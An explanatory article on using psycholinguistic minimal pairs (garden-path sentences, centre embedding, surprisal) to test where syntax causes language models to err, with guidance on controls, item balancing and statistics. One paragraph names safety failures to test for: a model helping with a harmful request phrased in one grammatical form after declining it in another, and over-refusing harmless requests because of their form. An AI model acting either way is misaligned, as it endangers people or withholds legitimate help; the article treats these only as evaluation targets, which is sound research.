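# Using psycholinguistic stimulus design to find syntax-triggered failures in language models

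## What controlled sentences can reveal about a language model

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, often test reading with sets of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and match in nearly everything else. If readers slow down or misunderstand one version, that grammatical difference is the most likely reason. Since about 2016, linguists and computer scientists have run such sentences through language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, to find out where syntax (the way words combine into phrases and clauses) causes the models to make errors.

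One pair of sentences is enough to show the method:

- The girl fed the lamb remained calm.
- The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm.

Most people who read "The girl fed the lamb" picture a girl giving food to an animal. When they reach "remained", which has no subject under that reading, they have to reinterpret the sentence to mean that a girl who was served lamb stayed calm. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) continue the sentence with "despite having asked for beef", which makes the intended meaning clearer. Adding "who was" after "The girl" prevents the wrong reading without changing the meaning.

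A garden-path sentence is one whose opening leads readers to an interpretation that later words rule out. The disambiguating word, here "remained", is the word that rules it out. The construction is the grammatical pattern being tested, in this case a reduced relative clause, which is a relative clause with "who was" omitted. The target is the sentence that contains the construction, and the control is a matched version without it. Together they form a minimal pair.

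The pair comes from the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing (SAP) Benchmark. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) recorded the reading times of 2,000 people for the benchmark in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. Each participant saw a row of dashes and pressed a key to uncover one word at a time, while the previous word turned back into dashes. The time between key presses is the word's reading time. Readers often slow down slightly after the word that causes difficulty, so the researchers compared the target with the control on the disambiguating word and the two words after it. People read these words more slowly in the target. Since "remained" is the same word in both versions, its length and rarity can't explain the difference. The researchers also revised their sentences until raters gave the unambiguous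 versions a mean plausibility above 5 on a 7-point scale.

The match is still imperfect because the control is two words longer and "remained" appears two words later in it. Few minimal pairs in this literature are strictly minimal, so it helps to check what else differs within each pair.

### What a language model computes

A language model uses about the same amount of computation on an easy word as on a hard one, so it has no reading time to measure, but researchers can measure the probabilities it assigns to words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", its example model gives 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the model picks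 a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learns the probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token over and over in a very large body of text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later training stages, points out that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well produce another question, about Germany. Those later stages are called post-training. Developers usually begin by showing the model instructions paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate. They then tune it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), this preference tuning steers a model towards traits such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and is one of the stages where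 a chatbot learns refusal, the habit of declining harmful requests. Many developers add a stage in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Models trained this way often have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

Researchers usually convert a word's probability into its surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

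Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits, because 16 is 2⁴. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero. As an invented example, suppose a model gives "remained" a probability of 1/16 after "The girl who was fed the lamb" and 1/256 after "The girl fed the lamb". The surprisals are 4 and 8 bits, and the difference of 4 bits is the model's garden-path effect. Surprisal is a purely mathematical term, and Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that calling a model "surprised" does not attribute a human state to it.

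In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) used surprisal as the model's counterpart of human reading time. They drew on the psycholinguists John Hale and Roger Levy's theory that a word's difficulty for a reader is proportional to its surprisal. Researchers dispute whether this holds for garden-path sentences. Either way, a high surprisal at "remained" reveals only that the earlier words made it improbable. To learn which interpretation the model ends up with, researchers have to ask it a question about the sentence or set a task that depends on how the model interprets it.

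### The constructions

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models such questions, covering seven constructions that psycholinguists already knew were hard for people. The sentences about the lamb below come from the SAP Benchmark, and the other examples come from the paper's materials.

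| Construction | Example of a target | What goes wrong | What it seems to demand of a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative (garden path) | The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | The girl seems to feed the lamb. | Giving up a first reading |
| NP/S (garden path) | The girl found the lamb remained calm. | The girl seems to find a lamb. | Giving up a first reading |
| NP/Z (garden path) | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm. | The girl seems to attack the lamb. | Giving up a first reading |
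| NP/VP (garden path) | The complex houses married soldiers. | The sentence seems to be about complicated houses. | Giving up a first reading |
| Double centre embedding | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Readers lose track of who did what. | Holding several unfinished clauses in memory |
| Similarity-based interference | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | The barber seems to climb the mountain. | Keeping two similar nouns apart |
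| Depth charge | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | The sentence seems to warn against ignoring injuries. | Working through several negations against common sense |

The garden-path labels show what the ambiguous words could be. In the NP/S type, "found" can take a noun phrase (NP) as its object or a whole clause (S, for sentence). In the NP/Z type, "attacked" can take an object or none at all (Z, for zero), and a comma after the verb prevents the misreading. In the NP/VP type, "houses" looks like part of a noun phrase but turns out to be the verb. Huang and colleagues call NP/Z the Transitive/Intransitive ambiguity, and Amouyal and colleagues call it Subject/Object. In all four types, the reader has to drop one interpretation and build another, and people often keep part of the old one.

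Centre embedding places a clause between the subject and verb of another clause. In the double version, the reader meets three nouns before the first verb and has to match them to their verbs in reverse order. For example, "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" means that the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat. "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat" is an unusually good control because it contains the same eleven words in a different order. Neither vocabulary nor length can therefore explain a difference in how a model handles the two sentences.

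To test interference, Amouyal and colleagues made the control sentence by replacing "the barber" with "you" and keeping the relative clause in place. The two versions therefore have the same structure but differ in how similar their two nouns are. An error on the target sentence is evidence that the model confused similar words inside a demanding structure, which is somewhat different from failing on the structure itself.

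The depth-charge sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" has the same grammar as "No dog is too small to be trained," which means that every dog can be trained, however small. The head injury sentence therefore means that every head injury can be ignored, however trivial. People generally take it to mean that no head injury should be ignored, which is more sensible. The grammar and the reader's knowledge of the world support different interpretations, and a wrong answer alone cannot show which of them was responsible.

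These explanations concern human memory and reading habits, and they may not carry over to models. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that a transformer, the network design behind most current models, keeps the earlier words of a text available without decay. They suggest that this may protect models from the confusion among nouns that makes deeply embedded sentences hard for people. Amouyal and colleagues found that the strongest models mastered embedding and interference but still misread many garden-path sentences. They offer a related, untested conjecture that a larger working memory helps keep nouns apart but does little to get rid of a wrong interpretation.

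### How the method reached language models

The first sentences borrowed from psycholinguistics to test language models tested subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", but "cabinet" is closer, and people sometimes say "is" by mistake. Psychologists had studied such errors for decades when Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, looked for them in an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They cut Wikipedia sentences off just before the verb and trained the network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

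The network predicted the wrong verb number in only 0.83% of cases. This low error rate overstates its grasp of syntax, because most sentences don't require syntax for this task. A version that saw only the nouns still got about 95% right. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet", the error rate rose to around 6%. When such a noun was inside a relative clause, the error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with a word like "that" and 25% if that word was missing. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases.

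Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a model syntax. But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that Gulordava and others found soon afterwards, in 2018, that a different LSTM language model handled agreement well, even in grammatical nonsense where word meanings could not help.

Later work kept the practice of looking separately at the sentences where syntax matters. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs of such sentences from templates instead of searching for them in existing text. A typical pair is "The farmer near the parents smiles" and the same sentence with "smile", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability. Marvin and Linzen justified the method by arguing that a model's average success at predicting text mostly reflects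 common word combinations. They cited an experiment in which one network predicted text slightly better than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. One pair contrasts "Which bikes is John fixing?" with "Which is John fixing bikes?" GPT-2, the best model tested, chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people. In the same year, Futrell and colleagues tested four networks on garden-path pairs. All four showed higher surprisal at "took off" in "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle" than in the version with a comma after "scratched". In two of them, both trained on large amounts of text, the missing comma had a smaller effect when "struggled", which cannot take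 an object, replaced "scratched". Those two had evidently learned something about which verbs allow the wrong reading.

These scores are now out of date. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of models on agreement pairs in 101 languages. The largest base models chose the grammatical sentence 97 to 99% of the time in the seven languages with the most text online, but only 62 to 69% of the time in those with the least, where guessing would give 50%. Post-trained versions scored about three points lower in the seven languages, although some of that gap may come from the chat format used to present the sentences to them. There is little doubt left that models can tell a correct verb from an incorrect one, at least in English. These results don't show whether a grammatical sentence can still cause models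 to make mistakes. Testing that requires pairs like the one about the lamb, where both versions are correct English.

### What counts as a syntax-triggered failure

A syntax-triggered failure is an error that appears with the target sentence but not with its control, and that differences in meaning, words, length or chance do not explain. Without the control, the effect of syntax can look much larger than it is. One of the NP/Z items that Amouyal and colleagues used reads "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the question is whether the man hunted the deer. The correct answer is no, since the sentence does not say what he was hunting. People answered items of this type correctly only 13.3% of the time, but they were correct only 19.1% of the time on controls such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". A man who is hunting while a deer runs past is probably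 hunting the deer, so people tended to answer yes in both cases. Syntax accounts for at most the difference between the two rates, about six percentage points.

Chance can also produce a difference between a target sentence and its control, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. One wrong answer to a target and one right answer to its control are therefore weak evidence that the construction caused the error. The claim that it did must rest on error rates over many pairs that test the same construction with different words.

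Such a failure can make a model misread a sentence, reason wrongly from it, or respond unsafely. Misreading is the simplest case. A model that takes "The chef hired last month worked overtime" to mean that the chef hired somebody has made an error, whatever it does next. Misreading also occurs outside yes-or-no questions. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant found matching results when they asked models to paraphrase or draw garden-path sentences.

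A sentence's syntax can impair a model's reasoning even when the model reads the sentence correctly. For example, a model might be given this invented problem: "The clerk paid forty dollars gave half of it to a friend. How much did the clerk keep?" If the model thinks the clerk handed over the forty dollars, it has misread the sentence, and its arithmetic hardly matters. But it might correctly answer that the clerk received the money and still get the sum wrong more often than when the problem begins "The clerk who was paid forty dollars". To detect this second kind of failure, which would be one of reasoning, an experimenter has to ask both who received the money and how much the clerk kept.

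Responding safely is less closely tied to comprehension. A model fails here if it helps with a harmful request in one grammatical form after declining it in another, or if it refuses a harmless request because of its form, which is over-refusal. A model that gives working instructions for something dangerous has generally understood the request, so high scores on comprehension questions provide little reassurance about safety. Refusal depends heavily on post-training, and so on whether the training examples covered the grammatical forms that people actually use in their requests.

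## How to build test items that isolate syntax

A test set begins with a hypothesis about why a construction should be hard. To be testable, the hypothesis needs a target, a control, a measurement and a predicted direction for the difference. "Models struggle with reduced relatives" is too loose because it lacks a comparison and a way to measure the struggle. For the lamb sentences, a testable hypothesis might be that a model will more often say the girl did the feeding when "who was" is missing.

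The hypothesis also determines what has to stay fixed. The sentences in a pair should be equally plausible if the pair tests syntax, and should differ in plausibility only if that is what is being tested. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" may mislead people because hunting deer is common. If so, a less plausible object should mislead them less. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* (Ceháková and Chromý, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced the deer with a plane that flew over the woods. People were less likely to say that the man had hunted the plane than the deer, although the syntax was the same. Other experiments in the review found such an effect only for some types of sentence, or not at all.

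### Matching the words

Psycholinguists write their sentences in item sets. Each set expresses one small scenario in every version the experiment needs. The SAP Benchmark has 24 sets for its three garden-path constructions. The lamb sentences form one such set, and Timkey and colleagues show that their controls add only "who was", "that" or a comma. Because "the lamb remained calm" appears in all three constructions, Huang and colleagues could compare the constructions with one another as well as with their controls.

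Some constructions are hard to test with pairs that differ only in syntax. Amouyal and colleagues paired the depth-charge sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" with the control "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", which removes the negation but also swaps "trivial" for "severe". Their interference pairs change the question too, from "Did the barber climb the mountain?" to "Did you climb the mountain?" A difference in results between target and control could come from any of these changes. Sometimes the only solution is to write new sentences. For a Danish reading experiment in *Structure before Meaning*, the researchers added ten pairs that differed in a single phrase ("which plan" or "which floor"), because differences in the length and frequency of other words would have affected reading times.

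Word frequency matters even when target and control share their vocabulary, since a model may handle a construction well with common words and badly with rare ones. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 sets of BLiMP pairs in three frequency bands. They used the Zipf scale, on which one point is a tenfold difference in frequency and a score of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. Their common words scored between 3.5 and 5.5 and their rarest between 1.2 and 2.2. They looked up each inflected form separately, because "walks" and "walking" can differ in frequency. Rare words made whole sentences much less probable, yet the seven base models lost only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence. Agreement held up well, while the larger losses came in contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb allows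 a passive. Reduced relatives also depend on such knowledge, since readers must know that "fed" can mean "who was fed". With rare verbs, a gap in vocabulary could therefore look like a syntactic failure.

Rare words also tend to split into several tokens. A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and models divide words differently, so two words that match in one model may not match in another. The simplest protection is to keep the critical word identical in both versions. If a word has to change, the item writer can look for a replacement with the same number of tokens in every model tested. Punctuation needs the same check, because the comma that disambiguates an NP/Z sentence is usually a separate token.

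Plausibility and predictability are harder to look up, so researchers ask people about them before the main experiment. A writer who has seen forty versions of the same sentence is a poor judge of its predictability. For *Explaining away the impossible*, a separate group of 90 German speakers saw the sentences without their last word and supplied the word they thought fitted best. The share of people who chose a given word measures how predictable it was.

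### Balancing answers and adding fillers

In the examples that Amouyal and colleagues give, the correct answer to all four garden-path questions is "no". A model that always said "no" would get them all right, and one biased towards "yes" would seem to have misread every sentence. The control exposes such a bias because it affects both versions. But if a model always gives the same answer, its results can't differ between the versions. It is better to ask "Did the chef hire someone?" about half of the items and "Did someone hire the chef?" about the rest. Both questions test for the same misreading but have opposite correct answers.

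Word associations need balancing as well. Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, tested whether models can identify who did what in sentences such as "N1 bought N2 a gift". They point out that "teacher" occurs with "teach" far more often than with "learn", so a model could guess a role from the noun alone. To prevent this, they swapped the two people in each sentence and repeated the test with labels such as "Name B", which carry few such associations.

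Reading one version of a sentence changes how people read the next version. Experimenters therefore use a Latin square, which spreads the versions over several lists so that each reader sees every scenario once and every condition equally often. *The Effect of Distance on Sentence Processing by Older Adults* is a typical example, with 24 item sets in four versions, divided into four lists of 24 sentences, six per condition. The researchers added 72 fillers, which are sentences unrelated to the hypothesis, and made "yes" the correct answer to half of the questions.

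Fillers keep readers from learning the pattern of the experiment. In the Swedish study *A Rational Model of Incremental Argument Interpretation*, every critical sentence that opened with a full noun had its object first. Readers can pick up a regularity like that within a session, so the researchers added fillers in which the opening noun was the subject.

A language model that gets each prompt in a fresh conversation carries nothing over from the last one, so the items don't need to be divided into lists. The prompt can still reveal the pattern, however. Amouyal and colleagues showed their models a few solved examples before each question and made sure that none contained the constructions under test. They also combined two sets of instructions with four orderings of the examples, which gave eight prompts per item and reduced the risk that one phrasing would decide the result. Fillers are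 still useful with models because if a model fails on ordinary sentences in the same format, its errors on the targets are weak evidence about syntax.

### Invariance tests and contrast tests

Three short sentences contain both kinds of test:

- The nurse thanked the pilot.
- The pilot was thanked by the nurse.
- The nurse was thanked by the pilot.

The test question is who gave thanks. The active sentence "The nurse thanked the pilot" and the passive "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" mean the same, so they form an invariance test, in which the answer should not change. "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" reverses the roles, so pairing it with the active sentence makes a contrast test, in which the answer should change.

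A model that always replied "the nurse", regardless of the sentence, would pass the invariance test and fail the contrast test. A model that always named the first person mentioned would fail both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought both kinds of test to language technology from software engineering, where programmers check how a program's output changes when they alter its input in a known way. An invariance test is attractive because it needs no answer key, but for the same reason it can't distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones.

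In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and deleted more and more of each problem's text. Even with 90% of the text gone, the models' programs passed the original tests 85% of the time. When the researchers instead reversed a key word, for example from "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the tests for the old problem. Even that figure overstates how often the models responded to the change, because it includes programs that were simply broken. The function's name often identified the problem, and with the name hidden, the median pass rate after heavy deletion was 65%. The models' stability was misleading because they had probably recognised familiar problems and reproduced familiar solutions.

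In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets by having experts make small edits that usually changed the correct answer. A model counted as consistent on a set only if it got every version right. Models scored lower on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases. Gardner and colleagues note that these sets can reveal a failure but can't establish that a model has mastered the skill, since nobody can write every possible edit.

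Edits to logic problems show the same asymmetry. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) changed single logical terms in problems from the FOLIO dataset and used a theorem prover to check whether the answer changed. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gained 3.6 points when the answer stayed the same and lost 23.3 when it changed. It gave the original answer to 27.5% of the problems whose answer had changed. It might have memorized the originals or failed to follow the new logic. The edits that preserved the answer still changed what the premises said, so they don't meet the strict definition of an invariance test, which keeps the whole meaning the same.

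An invariance test isolates syntax only if the rewritten question keeps the original's vocabulary as well as its meaning. A free paraphrase changes both vocabulary and syntax. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests the two changes separately, using one version of each question with synonyms and another with the same words in a new sentence structure.

### A complete item set

The example of the clerk who was paid forty dollars can be extended into a full item set for a reasoning problem. Every version opens with "A clerk arrived at work with sixty dollars" and ends with "How much money did the clerk have in the end?", and only the middle varies. The longer problems add one sentence before the question: "At home, the clerk divided the money equally among four envelopes and gave one to a sister."

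| Version | Middle sentence | Answer, short problem | Answer, long problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The clerk paid forty dollars at noon went straight home. | $100 | $75 |
| Control with added words | The clerk who was paid forty dollars at noon went straight home. | $100 | $75 |
| Control with a different verb | The clerk given forty dollars at noon went straight home. | $100 | $75 |
| Contrast | The clerk paid forty dollars at noon and went straight home. | $20 | $15 |

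Each control has a different flaw. Adding "who was" keeps the verb but makes the sentence two words longer. Using "given", which can't be the main verb here, keeps the length but changes a word. If a model does worse on the target than on both controls, neither length nor verb choice explains the result well. The contrast sentence adds only "and" to the target, which makes the clerk the one handing over the money.

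Different wrong answers suggest different mistakes. A model that answers $20 to the short target has probably taken the clerk to be the payer, whereas $90 would suggest an arithmetic error. The experimenter also tests comprehension directly in a separate conversation, asking "Did the clerk receive forty dollars at noon?" for half of the sets and "Did the clerk hand over forty dollars at noon?" for the others.

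A model could still succeed by always adding, so half of the sets should require subtraction, as in "The driver charged forty dollars at noon went straight home". If the driver started with $60, the correct answer is $20, because someone charged him forty dollars. The garden-path reading, in which the driver charged someone else, gives $100.

The remaining weakness is that a reader might take the target for a typing error, since adding one "and" would make it an ordinary sentence. The reader might then mentally add the word, which would be reasonable with a message from a stranger, and give the same $20 answer as someone who misread the sentence. The experimenter can repeat the test with a note that every sentence is complete and correct, and see whether the answers change.

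### Crossing structure with difficulty

Including both short, easy problems and long, hard ones among the target and control items creates a two-by-two design. This design can distinguish a model that misreads the sentence from one that reads it correctly and then reasons worse.

Suppose that a model reads the sentence correctly with probability r and, having done so, calculates correctly with probability a. If a misreading always leads to a wrong answer, then:

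accuracy = r × a

Suppose a model reads the control correctly 98% of the time and the target 90% of the time. When it reads a problem correctly, it always gets the short sum right but gets the long one right only 80% of the time. If the target lowers accuracy only by causing more misreadings, accuracy should fall from 98% to 90% on the short problem and from about 78% to 72% on the long one. The drop is smaller on the long problem because the model would have got some of the misread problems wrong anyway.

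Now suppose the model scores 60% on the long target instead of 72%. Misreading can't account for those 12 points, so the construction must have made the calculation itself less reliable. This inference holds only if the model reads the sentence equally well in short and long problems, which the experimenter can test by asking the comprehension question after both.

The same layout works with other factors. CenterBench, a benchmark of centre-embedded sentences, varies plausibility along with structure. A design can include more factors, but each one multiplies the number of versions. The Swedish study crossed three factors and needed eight versions of each of its 32 items.

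### Who should check the items

Language models now write many test items. OpenAI's GPT-5 filled in the templates for CxMP, and Oba and Sugawara then asked three native speakers about each of 896 items. The majority chose the intended answer for 96.65% of them, and all three agreed on 83.59%. Human checking is slow and expensive, so researchers may be tempted to have a model do that too.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested what happens when language models validate minimal pairs. They used 348 English pairs from BLiMP, with about 20 human judges per pair, and 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, a Quebec French benchmark, with 12 judges per pair. In 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones, no more than half of the judges chose the sentence labeled as good in the benchmark. A useful validator would catch these doubtful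 pairs. Tang and Qu asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence in each pair, and separately to rate every sentence from 1 to 5.

When choosing between the English sentences, the models agreed with the human majority on 93.7 to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But they caught only 9 to 20% of the doubtful pairs, while a single person caught 47%. Most of a benchmark's labels are right, so a validator that nearly always agrees with the label will score well on agreement but miss most of the doubtful pairs. The ratings caught more doubtful pairs but also produced many more false alarms. There were only 19 doubtful pairs in English, so these rates are rough, and a planned comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive.

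The effect on benchmark scores was clearer. Tang and Qu ran ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on both datasets. Among pairs that people had accepted, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini flagged as faulty than on those it passed (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Flagged pairs were harder in all 70 combinations of validator and tested model. Pairs that a single human judge flagged were also harder, but by 13.7 points. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. In French, the Gemini filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of them doubtful, and kept 27 doubtful pairs.

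In one French item, for example, about 92% of the judges preferred a sentence with the word "copinages" to the same sentence with "plugs". Six of the seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the "copinages" sentence. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models share such preferences because they learned from similar text, though their data can't confirm this.

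Tang and Qu then fixed every detail of the procedure in advance and repeated it on 756 Dutch pairs. The flagged pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points, and deleting them raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. The Dutch results were weaker in one respect, because filtering by model and filtering by people produced about the same average score. In the original two datasets, the ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, so the flagged pairs mainly undermine claims about how close models are to mastering a language. They recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

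Relying on a model to check test items is probably riskier for garden paths, where both versions are grammatical, than for pairs that contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model that misreads "The clerk paid forty dollars at noon went straight home" may well report that the sentence is ungrammatical or that the answer key is wrong. Deleting the item because of that report would remove the failure the test was meant to find.

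### Counting pairs

Imagine that a model has answered 100 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Control right** | 70 | 11 |
| **Control wrong** | 3 | 16 |

The model got 81 of 100 controls and 73 of 100 targets right, a drop of 8 percentage points. In 86 pairs it got both versions right or both wrong, so those pairs don't show which version is harder. The evidence comes from the other 14 pairs, where it got only the control right in 11 and only the target right in 3.

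McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the construction made no difference. Each of the 14 pairs would then be like the toss of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting three or fewer heads in 14 tosses:

p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 16,384 ≈ 0.057

This is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The sensible conclusion is that 100 pairs were too few, not that syntax had no effect. One more pair on the control's side (12 against 3) would have brought p down to about 0.035, and 400 pairs with the same proportions would have brought it far below 0.001.

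*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pairing helps because some items are harder than others in any form, and subtracting the two scores within each pair removes that shared variation. In the example, the standard error of the 8-point drop is about 5.9 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and 3.7 if it accounts for it. Miller's formula gives a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero even though the exact test narrowly fails to reach significance. The formula relies on an approximation that is shaky with only 14 informative pairs, so the exact test is safer here. The experimenter should choose a test before seeing the data.

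### Asking more than once

Because a chatbot's answers vary, the experimenter should ask each version several times and use the proportion of correct answers. If a model gets the control version right nine times in ten and the target version six times in ten, that pair contributes a difference of 0.3. Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repetition helps less, because it can't make up for having too few questions.

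Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce randomness in the results, unless the low setting is itself of interest. If a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, at the low setting it would always get the first right and the second wrong. This turns the randomness into a difference between questions, which repetition can't average out.

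*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how unreliable single answers can be. It compared two versions of Meta's Llama model on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, using ten answers per question from each version and a single low-temperature answer as a check. The single answers suggested that 329 questions had changed between right and wrong, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over the ten answers. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably. Comparing two grammatical forms by single answers has the same problem.

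### Variation between items

Collecting ten answers to each of 20 item sets gives 200 answers per version, but still covers only 20 scenarios. If the whole effect comes from three unusual verbs, it reflects those verbs rather than the syntax. Huang and colleagues collected 220 to 440 observations for every item, and their reading times still varied a good deal between sentences with the same structure.

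Standard errors have to account for related items, which are not independent evidence. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resampled whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, standard errors that allowed for the grouping were three times as large as those that ignored it. These methods require no new mathematics, and the routines in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, are decades old.

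Psycholinguists usually handle such data with a mixed-effects logistic regression. For the clerk problems, it would take roughly this form:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁·target + β₂·long + β₃·target·long + uᵢ + vᵢ·target

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). "Target" and "long" are 1 when the item has that property and 0 otherwise. The β terms are averages over all items. β₁ is the effect of the construction on short problems, β₂ is the effect of a longer problem, and β₃ is the extra effect of combining them. The other two terms are specific to item set i, where uᵢ allows some scenarios to be easier than others and vᵢ allows the construction to be more harmful in some scenarios than in others. Leaving out vᵢ is a common mistake that treats the construction as equally harmful everywhere and makes the result look more certain than it is.

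The regression can mislead anyone who wants to know whether syntax harms reasoning. In the earlier invented example, accuracy on the short problem fell from 98% to 90%, a drop of 1.7 in log-odds. On the long problem it fell from 78% to 60%, a drop of 0.9. Judged by β₃, the construction harms the long problem less, even though accuracy there fell 12 points more than misreading could explain. This happens because the same difference in percentage points is larger in log-odds near 100%. The better test compares the long-problem score with the predicted value, r × a.

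Testing many constructions also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of seven constructions has an effect, the chance that at least one of seven independent tests gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Amouyal and colleagues tested 31 models on all seven, which makes 217 comparisons and about 11 expected false positives if there are no real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with seven tests a p-value must be no higher than about 0.007. Holm's method, which Tang and Qu used, is a little less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides 0.05 by six for the next, and continues until a result fails.

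### Regression to the mean

Researchers who want to know whether rewording helps often start with the questions that a model got wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It will fail about 300 of them. If it is asked those 300 again, unchanged, it will get about 210 right. If someone had simplified the syntax before the second attempt, the change would seem to have fixed 70% of the failures. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because a group chosen for its bad results includes many items that the model failed by chance. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the improvement is usually smaller, but the model will still get some of the failed questions right in any wording. This caution applies to a study that rephrased maths problems that models had failed.

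An experimenter who rewrites only the questions a model failed needs a comparison group. Half of the failed questions go back to the model unchanged, and only the rewritten half's improvement beyond that of the unchanged half counts as an effect of syntax. It is better still to rewrite every question, including those the model got right.

Cacioli's data show a similar pattern. Of 454 questions that the older Llama model had answered correctly no more than 20% of the time, the newer version did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Of 187 that the older model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, the newer version did worse on 105 and better on none. Part of this was inevitable, since a score near zero has little room to fall and one near 100% has little room to rise. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but a test containing only the hard questions would have shown a large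 improvement, and one containing only the easy questions would have shown a large decline.

Counting changes in only one direction leads to the same error. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports a test with 677 pairs of maths problems that differed in names or number formats, and it defines a "flip" as a right answer that becomes wrong. That definition gives 11 flips in the 100 invented pairs and leaves out the three that changed from wrong to right. Thatikonda and colleagues counted both directions. After two edits that preserved the answers, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on FOLIO rose only from 81.2% to 82.1%, but 27% of the problems that had received both edits switched between right and wrong. Some of those switches may also have occurred if the model had seen the same problem twice.

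Choosing items by the models' failures also makes it hard to compare models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) used a fixed rule to generate examples of failed actions by software agents, and gave all models identical items. Collecting each model's own mistakes would have given every model a different test, because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes. Gardner and colleagues likewise wrote their contrast sets without using models, apart from a few early trials to find out which phenomena deserved attention.

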